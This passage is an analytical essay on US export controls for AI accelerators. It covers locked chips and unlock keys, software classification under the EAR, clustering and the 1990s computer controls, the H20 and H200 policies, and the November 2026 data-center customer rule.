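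For example, a company can ship a router with securely locked encryption without treating it as an encryption product, though the router may need a license for some other reason. BIS controls the key that unlocks the encryption when a customer abroad buys it. The encryption entries separately list items that activate controlled encryption, in 5A002.b for equipment and in matching entries for software and technology. BIS can be less strict about the locked router because the license requirement applies to the key instead. Note 2 may also exist because encryption keys already had their own rules.

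BIS later tightened the definition, explaining in the Federal Register (2015) that the original wording had left a loophole that could let manufacturers get around the encryption controls. It did not describe the loophole, but said the exclusion was meant to release equipment whose encryption needs something like a license key that is "securely kept and bound to the equipment being activated". The present definition requires activation to be tied to a single unit or a single customer, so one likely concern was a key that worked on every unit of a model. A manufacturer could have shipped thousands of "locked" routers without an export license and then let the buyers share one key.

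BIS has since reworded the entry without changing what it covers. In one revision, it moved the treatment of locked products from an exclusion note into the main text of 5A002.a. Later, in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), BIS changed the text to cover encryption that someone can activate "by any means other than secure" cryptographic activation. The new wording makes it clearer that a lock helps the exporter only if it is secure.

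The policy also has international support because it comes from the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. A manufacturer can therefore expect broadly similar treatment in other member countries. The United States adopted 3A090 on its own, so a BIS policy on locked AI chips would not have that support at first.

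### The encryption rule applied to an AI chip

Suppose the Malaysian chip has an 800-square-millimeter die and a TPP of 2,300 as shipped, which rises to 5,200 when the designer unlocks the remaining arithmetic units. As shipped, its performance density is about 2.9, so it falls just outside 3A090. Unlocking the units raises its TPP above the 4,800 limit, so 3A090.a then covers it.

If BIS applied the encryption rule and the lock was secure, the designer could ship all 20,000 chips to Malaysia without a license, as in the original example. But the key would now be controlled, and the designer would need a license to send it. BIS could ask who was renting the chips, so it would decide with better information than it had when they shipped. It could also license keys for 5,000 of the chips and wait to see what happened before licensing the rest.

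Under the encryption rule, a chip with an insecure lock would count as a 3A090.a chip from the day it left the factory. The old "programmable to have" wording might have covered even a chip with a secure lock, so the encryption rule is more favorable to exporters. Like the old wording, it would not count permanently disabled units.

The encryption rule would need several changes to work for chips. The simplest is that BIS would want a separate key for each chip, not one key for everything a customer owns. Whether a customer activates 50 routers or 60 matters little for encryption, but the number of chips is the main concern for AI. If the operator had a key that worked on any chip it owned, it could buy 5,000 more locked chips secondhand and unlock those too. Separate keys would mean 20,000 keys in this case, which software can generate easily.

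BIS would also have to define "secure." The encryption definition gives examples of mechanisms but no standard for how hard a lock must be to break. Exporters classify many encryption products themselves, and a chip designer would have an interest in judging its own lock secure. BIS could require an outside laboratory to attack the lock before the first shipment. It would also need a policy for locks that fail later. The fairest policy would probably treat chips shipped before the failure as lawful exports and count later shipments at their unlocked performance.

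The more serious difficulty is that a failed lock has worse consequences on an AI accelerator than on an encryption product. The accelerator customer gets working hardware that was difficult to obtain and that BIS cannot get back, whereas the encryption customer gets something it could often have had from free software. In this example, each chip gains 2,900 points of TPP, so all 20,000 together gain 58 million, roughly the combined TPP of 3,700 Nvidia H100s. A single design weakness might unlock every chip that has it. BIS could reasonably accept the encryption rule for routers but refuse it for accelerators, or accept it only for small shipments.

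None of this is currently BIS policy, so a designer that shipped locked accelerators based on the encryption rule would be relying on an analogy.

### How the EAR classifies software for controlled chips

If the designer sends a firmware update instead of a key, the update needs its own classification. For 3A090 chips, the main software entry is 3D001, which covers software specially designed for the "development" or "production" of the listed items. 4D090 similarly covers software for developing or producing 4A090 computers. In the EAR, "development" means the stages before mass production, such as design and prototyping, and "production" includes manufacture, assembly and testing. Neither entry covers software for "use", the EAR's term for operating, installing and maintaining a product.

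BIS has long regulated computers in much the same way. In the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013), it removed "use" software from part of 4D001, an older entry for computers, saying it could identify none of concern there. It kept controlling software for developing and producing fast computers, but raised the computer speed at which that control begins. Federal Register rules raised it from 0.25 to 0.60 weighted teraflops (a measure of peak speed) in 2014 and to 1.0 in 2015.

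This made sense when the main worry was that another country would learn to build advanced computers. It works less well when the worry is what someone can do with a computer they already have. The design tools engineers use to create an accelerator can fall under 3D001, but the driver and compiler that make the finished accelerator useful generally do not. They are usually EAR99, or fall under a lightly controlled entry because they contain ordinary encryption. A company can send them to most customers without a license, though not to most companies on the Entity List or to embargoed countries.

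Firmware that unlocks arithmetic units is harder to classify. The customer installs it on a finished chip, like any other update, so it looks like "use" software. But the chip does not meet 3A090 until the firmware runs, so BIS could argue that installing it is the last stage of production. The firmware would then fall under 3D001 and generally need a license for the same places as the chip. This argument is reasonable, but BIS does not appear to have made it publicly, and it would have to explain why an ordinary speed improvement is different. A sensible test would be whether the software raises the chip's TPP.

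One of BIS's license exceptions already makes a similar distinction. It lets a company send bug fixes for software it exported lawfully, provided the fixes go to the same customer and do not enhance what the original software could do. Turning on hundreds of arithmetic units would clearly be an enhancement.

The rules can also differ for source code, which programmers write, and object code, the compiled version. Under BIS's definition of an export, a company exports controlled source code if it shows the code to a foreign engineer in its California office, but giving the same engineer the object code there is not an export.

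### Published software

These classifications apply only to software that is subject to the EAR, and published software generally is not. Under § 734.7, software is published once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for example by posting it on a website open to everyone. Open-source code usually meets this test.

The exclusion is partly practical, because requiring a license to send code to Malaysia would achieve very little when people there can download it from a public website. The other reason is constitutional. In the 1990s a law professor, Peter Junger, challenged the EAR's limits on posting encryption source code online, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The government could still restrict code if it justified the restriction in court.

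The exclusion covers a lot of valuable accelerator software. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, is open source, and so are several compilers for particular chips. Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022 but kept the firmware proprietary. Firmware is the layer that could unlock arithmetic units, and manufacturers normally keep it private and sign it with their own keys.

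A program that is free to download may not count as published under the EAR if its license forbids users to pass it on. A private version sent to one customer before release does not count either. Some encryption software remains subject to the EAR even after publication unless it meets extra conditions. BIS relaxed these conditions in 2021 by no longer requiring email notices for publicly available encryption source code, except where the code uses non-standard cryptography.

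The text of the EAR also does not settle whether a key remains controlled once a company publishes it. Suppose the designer posted a single key on its website that unlocked every chip of the Malaysian model. The designer could argue that the key was published software and therefore outside the EAR. BIS could reply that a string of characters is not a program, and that § 734.19 treats the key as a stand-in for hardware, which cannot be published. BIS would have the better argument on policy, since otherwise any company could avoid the control on keys by posting them.

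### One unlock from four suppliers

In this example, the chips are subject to the EAR, the operator in Malaysia is on no list and has no Chinese parent, and the unlocked chip falls under 3A090.a. The operator could get the enabling software from the US chipmaker, a foreign company, an open-source project or its own engineers. If the lock is secure, only the chipmaker, or someone it has equipped to do so, can open it. The other sources are possible mainly when the lock is weak or has failed.

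When the US chipmaker sends the file from California, it exports the file but does not export the chips again, because they stay where they are. BIS has the authority to require a license for the file, but it is uncertain whether the current rules do so. If the file is a key to a dormant function, Note 2 takes it out of § 734.19(b), and there is no published policy on what applies instead. If the file is firmware, BIS could argue that it is "production" software under 3D001. A careful company would ask BIS before sending either. The answer would be much simpler if the operator were on the Entity List, because most listed companies can receive almost nothing subject to the EAR without a license.

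A chipmaker might try to avoid sending any file by including the unlocking code in the original firmware and later telling the operator which setting to change. The lock would then be very weak, and under the encryption rule the chip would have been controlled from the beginning.

If a German firm sends the file from Munich and is passing on the US chipmaker's key, it is reexporting a US item, and a license can be required on the same uncertain grounds as before. If the firm wrote the software itself, nothing has left the United States, so the EAR apply only if the de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule covers the software. Software with only a little US code would probably stay below the de minimis limit. BIS tells companies they need not calculate the US share if the foreign-made product would not need a license for its destination.

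The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips mainly covers chips, computers and the technology behind them, so it probably wouldn't cover software that someone writes independently to run a finished chip. The German firm would be in a weaker position if the chipmaker had given it confidential design information, because that transfer may have needed a license and could bring the resulting software under US law. German law would probably add few restrictions, because 3A090 is an entry on the US control list.

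In an open-source project, volunteers in several countries might post the enabling code on a public website for the operator to download. If the code counts as "published" under the EAR, it is not subject to those regulations, and nobody needs a license to post or download it, even if most of the volunteers live in the United States. But if a US volunteer privately sent the operator an unfinished version, that would be an ordinary export of unpublished software. A volunteer who posted the chipmaker's stolen signing key would raise the same unresolved question as a company that publishes a key, along with more obvious legal problems.

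If the operator's own engineers write the software and run it in the same building, there is no export or reexport. An in-country transfer requires a change in end use or end user, and making a chip faster is not obviously either. According to BIS, a company that exports a chipmaking tool to a warehouse and later installs it in the factory that was always going to receive it has not made an in-country transfer. By the same reasoning, an operator that unlocks its chips and goes on serving the same banks has probably not made a transfer, in which case the unlocking itself cannot require a license.

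The chips may nevertheless have become 3A090 chips while in Malaysia, since under Note 2 a new feature can change a product's classification. The operator would then need a license to move them to Singapore or sell them to another Malaysian data center, even though it needed none to buy them. Its engineers may not know this, because nothing arrived from abroad to prompt a check and the original invoice still lists an uncontrolled chip.

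## Performance gained by joining chips and improving software

The Malaysian operator could get much of the benefit of unlocking its chips by joining them into one cluster while they are still locked. The 20,000 chips each have a TPP of 2,300, so their combined TPP is 46 million, about the same as 2,900 Nvidia H100s. They would still fall outside 3A090 because BIS applies its thresholds to each chip separately. The United States had a very similar problem with computers in the 1990s, and its controls mostly failed to keep up.

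### Replacing a few fast chips with many slower ones

The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip a full copy of the model and different examples to work on. The chips then exchange their proposed changes to the weights, average them, and start the next step. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model across chips, which then have to send each other more data.

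This traffic limits how much speed a cluster gains from adding chips. Suppose one chip needs 100 seconds of arithmetic for a step, and the exchange takes one second however many chips take part. Ten chips finish in 11 seconds, about nine times faster than one chip. A hundred chips finish in two seconds, 50 times faster, and a thousand chips are about 91 times faster. Quicker links shorten the exchange, and good parallel software hides part of it by keeping the chips calculating while data travels. Developers can also give a bigger cluster more work per step, so that the exchange takes a smaller share of the time.

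A buyer who cannot get H100s could use H20s instead. On paper, 6,686 H20s can do as much arithmetic as 1,000 H100s. The table assumes that the bigger cluster loses some efficiency, and that an H100 costs $30,000 and an H20 $12,000.

| | H100 cluster | Equivalent H20 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 7,641 |
| Share of peak speed in use | 40% | 35% |
| Eight-chip servers to connect | 125 | 956 |
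| Power for the chips | 0.7 megawatts | 3.1 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | $30 million | $92 million |

Most of the penalty is the price of the chips and the network, since the extra electricity costs less than $2 million a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A rich company could afford it. The 35 percent figure may also be too pessimistic, because the H20 has fast memory and links for a chip with so little computing power, which makes it easier to use that power fully.

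Developers can speed up either cluster by using numbers with fewer bits. An H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2,368 in both cases, so a developer who switches to 8 bits can nearly double the chip's useful speed without changing its classification. However, it is hard to keep rounding errors from degrading the model.

Better algorithms reduce the arithmetic needed to run a model, and no measurement of the chip would show this reduction. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, the software sends each piece of text through only a few parts of the model.

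### The computer controls of the 1990s

In 1992 the US Commerce Department required a license to export any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it, and by 2002 it was 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China and Russia (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

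The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study to find out which computers they could still control. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) proposed that a workable threshold has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically keep from foreign buyers, because it is small, sells in large numbers and passes through many dealers. They put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding military uses that require more than the lower bound. They found groups of such uses at around 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. If the lower bound rose above what every important military use needed, the control would have no purpose.

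In 1996 the government set the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia at 7,000.

Goodman and colleagues gave little weight to networks of ordinary computers in these figures, but they expected them to become a problem, because a network can be faster than any machine in it and a government can control it only if it can control at least one of the parts. They also expected better algorithms to reduce the computing power that some military work required, and reported a common claim that scientists with poor hardware become good at finding such algorithms.

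India received an American Cray supercomputer in 1986 for weather forecasting, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own machines from processors on the open market, and in 1992 introduced one with 64 of them. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

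*Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, was harsher, calling the system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled machines. The limit for China was then 28,000 MTOPS, and people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. However, the clusters performed at best about a third as well as the top purpose-built parallel machines, and some problems could not be split up at all. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Countries with plenty of cheap skilled labor could still run one.

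GAO collected several alternatives, none of them very promising. One was to control network equipment, but it was too late for that because factories around the world already made it. Another was to rate a computer by how far its owner could upgrade it, so that a machine with four processor sockets would count as a four-processor machine even if it shipped with one. Critics replied that this would not stop a customer from connecting several computers after delivery. The proposal is close to the "programmable to have" test that BIS later used for chip links.

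In 2006 the government changed the measure to Adjusted Peak Performance. An exporter counts only operations on long, 64-bit numbers, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for a vector machine, a specialized type that processes whole lists of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other machine. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector machine therefore needed a license at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations a second, while a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion before needing one. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledged that China already had commodity clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, the government stopped trying to control the clusters and concentrated on the rarer machines it could still control.

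BIS also stopped counting operations on short numbers, saying that counting them could make a machine look up to twice as good at scientific work as it was. AI turned out to need those operations, and TPP is now calculated using whichever number length gives a chip the highest score.

The 1990s are only a partial guide to AI chips. Clusters defeated the old controls because they were built from ordinary computers, which many countries made by the million. Far fewer companies can make a good AI accelerator, and training a large model requires faster links than much of the work done on early clusters. The 1990s are a much closer comparison for chips that Nvidia designs to fall just below a threshold and sells in very large numbers.

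### A license requirement for supercomputers

When BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, it also added a control on the assembled system. BIS was worried about military AI and about China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of racks 6.5 feet high covering 6,400 square feet of floor. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

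Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a seller to get a license if it knows, when it ships a listed chip or computer, that the item will help build, run, maintain or repair a supercomputer in China, Macau or another D:5 country. No license exceptions apply, and BIS normally presumes that it will deny applications for Chinese users. The listed items include much weaker chips than those in 3A090. For example, entry 3A991 starts at 8 trillion operations a second, far below an H20.

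This rule solves part of the clustering problem, since a chip too weak to fall under 3A090 can still need a license because of the system it will join. It doesn't help in Malaysia, which is not a D:5 country, so the operator there can link all 20,000 chips without triggering the rule. The other controls on use matter more there.

Software is a bigger gap because BIS lists chips, computers, assemblies and components in this part of § 744.23, but no software. The rule therefore does not require a license for a compiler that doubles a Chinese supercomputer's performance. The supercomputer definition also counts only 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, while AI developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers. A designer could cut a chip's 32-bit speed and keep its 8-bit speed, letting the buyer fit more AI computing under the limit.

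Whether a sale is lawful also depends on what the seller knows at the time. If a seller honestly expects its customer to build many small clusters and the customer later joins them, the original sale was probably lawful. Once the seller learns that the clusters were joined, it would need a license to send replacement chips.

### The dispute over the H20

The most important test of this rule involved the H20. In April 2025, IFP argued that Nvidia's pending sales to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were probably illegal even though the H20 fell outside 3A090. The orders came to at least $16 billion, or roughly 1.3 million chips. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops and would fill about 15,300 cubic feet in an ordinary layout, well under the volume limit. To avoid building a supercomputer, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over nearly 500 clusters. Companies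 rarely do that by choice, because large clusters are more efficient.

IFP also argued that Tencent had probably already broken the rule. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mentioned H20s, although they covered only fine-tuning, the shorter stage after the main training. IFP calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, and thought it more likely that Tencent had used a larger cluster.

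This depends on how one counts 32-bit arithmetic. IFP used the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but calculates with only 19 of them. In FP32, the full 32-bit format that engineers normally mean by "single precision", the H20's speed is only 44 trillion operations a second, which would put the threshold at 4,546 chips. IFP's argument from the size of the orders still holds at that threshold, since the buyers would have needed about 290 separate clusters. The case against Tencent becomes much weaker, because a lawful cluster could then have trained the model in about 67 to 151 days.

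IFP also thought that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on an illegal supercomputer, and whether it did also depends on which number format is counted. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed. Together they reach about 1,000 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, but only about 137 in FP32, which is under it. BIS's definition does not mention either format by name.

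What counts as one system is also somewhat unclear. BIS defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function." Thousands of chips training one model clearly meet that definition. But a company that fills a building with H20s to run hundreds of separate copies of a finished model, the task the H20 does best, could argue that it has hundreds of small systems.

Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a license for H20 exports to China and that the company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Under § 744.23, BIS can impose a license requirement by notice if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a buyer will use the items in a supercomputer. BIS did not have to show that anyone had built one, and it does not appear to have published a finding on Tencent. Nvidia's securities filing described the notice in terms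 of risk, so an IFP editor's note probably overstates the notice when it says the government told Nvidia that the exports violated the supercomputer rule.

Nvidia said publicly that month that it follows the government's instructions on what it can sell and where. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company could get good training results from smaller clusters than American companies thought necessary. His account would fit a company that had stayed below the limit, though he wasn't responding to IFP.

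### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, released in December 2024, the final training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek put much of its engineering work into getting around slow connections between chips. Each server held eight chips, and DeepSeek measured about 160 gigabytes a second between chips in the same server but only 50 between servers.

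V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each piece of text. The weights used for one piece can be spread across many servers, so DeepSeek limited each piece to four. Its engineers also wrote a schedule that overlaps calculation with communication, so the chips rarely wait for data. They did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and in tests on smaller models the error this added stayed below 0.25 percent.

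These methods worked but used up some of the hardware. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor clusters, about 15 percent, to manage communication. In a 2025 paper on the same system, DeepSeek's engineers asked chipmakers to build hardware to take over this job.

V3 is therefore good evidence for BIS's earlier conclusion that limiting link speed does not prevent efficient training. It is weaker evidence that software can replace fast chips, because the H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100. The 57 days also exclude earlier experiments, which need chips too. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

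### Whether better software defeats hardware limits

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that AI progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and that DeepSeek adapted to its hardware limits by using memory better and training on synthetic data. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. It also recommends thresholds on training compute and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, measures that would make little sense if computing power no longer mattered.

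Software progress is hard to measure, and estimates vary. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of nearly threefold a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the current rate at about fourfold a year. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but a high figure does not obviously strengthen the case for them.

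In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined where the gains came from. The earlier research implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but when they tested the main innovations one at a time on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with computing power, so the developers with the most chips gained the most from the switch.

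This supports the main reply to Chatham House, that efficient software makes good chips more valuable. A developer that learns to train a model for a third of the cost can train a better one for the same money, and Amodei argues that companies nearly always do. Many recent models also improve their answers by doing more calculation while working on a question, so extra chips remain useful after training.

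Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and a Chinese developer has 15 percent of an American rival's computing power. The Chinese developer can match the rival's present model in about 21 months. But if the rival uses the same software, its effective computing power will also have grown nearly sevenfold by then, and the Chinese developer will still have only 15 percent as much.

Whether the controls work therefore depends on their purpose. If the United States wants to stay ahead, faster software does not defeat them, as long as its companies get the improvements too. If it wants to keep others from gaining a particular ability, such as using a model to help design a weapon, the controls can only delay them. A fixed threshold also gets weaker each year. BIS set the supercomputer limit at 200 petaflops in October 2022. If efficiency had tripled every year since, BIS would have needed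 to cut the limit to about 2.5 petaflops by October 2026 to hold back the same models. Reaching that lower limit in FP32 would take 37 H100s, which fit in five servers.

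## Controls on who uses the chips and for what

When the Malaysian operator rents its chips to a Beijing AI company, only the user and the use change. BIS first dealt with such changes in May 2025, when it applied its old controls on weapons to AI training. In November 2026 it issued a rule specifically about data centers and their customers.

### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

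On May 13, 2025, BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule and published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. The statement explained how existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to a cloud provider, but it created no new requirement.

Under the statement, an exporter may need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A data center that already has the chips may need a license to begin such training, because the new use could count as an in-country transfer. Americans may also need a license to help with the training, for example as contractors.

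The second condition makes the guidance much narrower. A Beijing company training a general-purpose model usually has no stated military purpose, though the army could start using the finished model a year later. A data center operator could therefore rent the company 10,000 chips and honestly say that it knew of no weapons use. Still, the guidance established that BIS could treat a new use of chips already in a data center as a transfer, and the November 2026 rule depends on the same idea.

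### Buyers with a parent company in China

The headquarters test that BIS introduced in 2023 applies regardless of military purpose. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the test covers 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips, the matching 4A090 computers, and related ".z" items. BIS uses ".z" paragraphs for products that belong mainly to another entry but contain advanced chips, such as a server that also falls under the encryption controls.

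Confusion over whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters requirement arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved it from § 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end uses, to § 742.6, which deals mainly with destinations. Section 742.6 also contained the requirements that BIS later stopped enforcing. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS said that the pause applied only to chips that were not "for" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

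If a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary had ordered 1,000 H100s that summer, the seller would have needed a license unless one of a few license exceptions applied. The headquarters test would not have covered the same order from a locally owned Singapore company, which could then have rented the chips to the Shenzhen company. The guidance did little to discourage this, because bona fide data center operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR did not have to halt ongoing activity.

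### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. BIS implemented the licensing part the next month with a policy that allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of at least 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

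The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling to China without a license nine months earlier. The H200 is a 3A090 chip, so every sale still needs a license, but the policy makes BIS more willing to grant one.

The Federal Register text sets several conditions on supply and use, in addition to the laboratory tests described earlier. The applicant must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from chips for US customers. Its shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. For example, if AMD had shipped 100,000 MI325Xs for use in the United States, it could send up to 50,000 to China.

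Because the cap depends on each product's US sales, Nvidia could not ship a chip it designed only for China, while an older chip that sold very well in America would have a large allowance. The cap also counts units of each product, so it doesn't directly limit the total computing power China receives across products.

The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Those parties include companies that other parts of the EAR bar from receiving the chips. A Chinese cloud company with H200s therefore has to refuse some Chinese customers. BIS would find it hard to verify that it does, because BIS officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect a site in China.

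BIS kept its presumption of denial for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent that want the chips outside China. A Beijing company may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. This seems backward if the concern is physical control of the chips, but it keeps Chinese companies from building large clusters abroad that aren't subject to the January conditions.

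The number of H200s that have reached China is unclear. BIS keeps license applications confidential, so most information comes from companies. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the US government had approved small amounts for customers in China. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. BIS has not published a count of later approvals or shipments.

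### The November 2026 control on data centers

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since November 19, 2026, extends the controls from a data center's chips to its customers. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a BIS license if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies already covered by the headquarters test. BIS will review applications case by case.

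The data center can be in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restriction as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but the rule's text covers data centers "wherever located", and BIS was mainly concerned with those in third countries. A data center in Texas is probably outside the rule, because delivering a chip there from a US warehouse is not an export, and an in-country transfer can only happen abroad.

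According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers all of 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, all of 4A090, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology. This is broader than the supercomputer control, which lists no software, but it leaves out ordinary drivers and compilers.

The section also overrides the de minimis rule, so a foreign machine containing controlled US chips can require a license even if the chips make up only a small share of its value.

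BIS defined a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Dividing that figure by a chip's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for dense arithmetic, with the B200 and B300 figures taken from the versions sold in racks of 72.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
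| B200 | 40,000 | 301 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin, at its advertised training speed | 140,000 | 86 |
| Rubin, at its advertised inference speed | 200,000 | 61 |

Rubin is Nvidia's latest generation of chips, and also comes in racks of 72. A full rack is below the threshold at the training speed and above it at the inference speed. It is unclear which speed applies, because Nvidia's inference figure may not be for dense arithmetic, the only kind BIS counts.

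The threshold is fairly low by the standards of large AI companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year to rent. The Diffusion Rule was more generous to buyers without a Chinese parent. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes an exception that would have let each of these buyers receive 26.9 million TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, a year without a license.

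With 757 H100s, a Chinese company could still repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, at the efficiency DeepSeek reached with its H800s. TPP measures speed, and BIS's threshold apparently does not depend on how long the customer rents the chips. Renting 800 H100s for one weekend could therefore trigger the license requirement, while renting 700 for three years would not.

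### Linked data centers

A data center company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. Section 744.24 therefore also counts computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator ran two halls in Johor this way, with 500 H100s in each, they would count as one data center with about 15.8 million TPP.

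The definition is harder to apply when the customer connects chips rented from different companies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from a company in Malaysia and another 700 from a company in Japan, then write software that trains one model on both. Neither company would necessarily know about the other. Training across that distance is slow because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but running separate copies of a finished model is easy.

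It is also uncertain whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of an operator's customers combined. BIS's explanation refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. But the word "aggregate" and the summary's reference to supplying "companies" suggest one total for all of them. If each customer had its own limit, a data center could serve 20 unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a license, but an operator would take a considerable risk by relying on that reading.

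### A data center whose customers change

Suppose BIS agrees that the Malaysian operator's 20,000 chips became 3A090 chips when the designer's key raised each one's TPP to 5,200. It would take 2,308 of them to exceed 12 million TPP.

In January 2027 the operator rents 2,000 chips to a Beijing AI company. The chips have a combined TPP of 10.4 million, so § 744.24 does not require a license. The older controls still apply, and the operator could need a license if it knew that the company was training a model for military intelligence.

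In April a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary asks for 400 more chips, which would raise the total to 12.48 million TPP. If the operator has to add its customers' chips together, it needs a license before it provides the extra chips. When a data center's customers change after delivery, BIS puts the duty on the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the person holding the chips took part in the original sale.

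The chip designer does not need a license in April, because it isn't exporting or transferring anything. If it knows about the new customers and later ships 50 replacement chips to the data center, § 744.24 applies to that shipment too. Exporting 3A090 chips to Malaysia now generally requires a license, so the designer would probably need one for the replacements in any case.

The operator can cross the threshold without signing a new contract. Suppose it rents 3,000 chips to a Malaysian bank, and a Chinese financial group buys the bank. Even if the bank's employees and software stay the same, the operator is now supplying 15.6 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. The operator therefore needs to know, throughout the contract, who owns its customers. BIS expects data centers to look for direct and indirect ownership or control, which can be difficult to trace through private holding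 companies.

Resellers create a similar problem. If a Singapore cloud company rents 5,000 of the chips from an operator and resells access to customers in Beijing, the operator is indirectly supplying those customers. BIS rules cover indirect access, but whether a shipment or transfer needs a license still depends on what the party making it knows.

All this assumes that the chips fall under 3A090, so the rule on customers has the same gap as the item control. If the designer had never sent the key, the operator could rent all 20,000 chips to the Beijing company under § 744.24, even though the chips' combined TPP of 46 million is almost four times the threshold.

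### Recommendation systems and existing customers

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts people see on shopping and social media sites. It decided these do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, a Chinese shopping company might have needed a license to run its ordinary foreign business.

The exemption is difficult to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. ByteDance, for example, runs video apps that depend on recommendations and also develops large language models. A data center operator may be able to see how busy its chips are without knowing which of these jobs they are doing. It could put recommendation work on separate servers and ask the customer to promise not to use them for anything else, but it would still need a way to check that the customer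 kept the promise.

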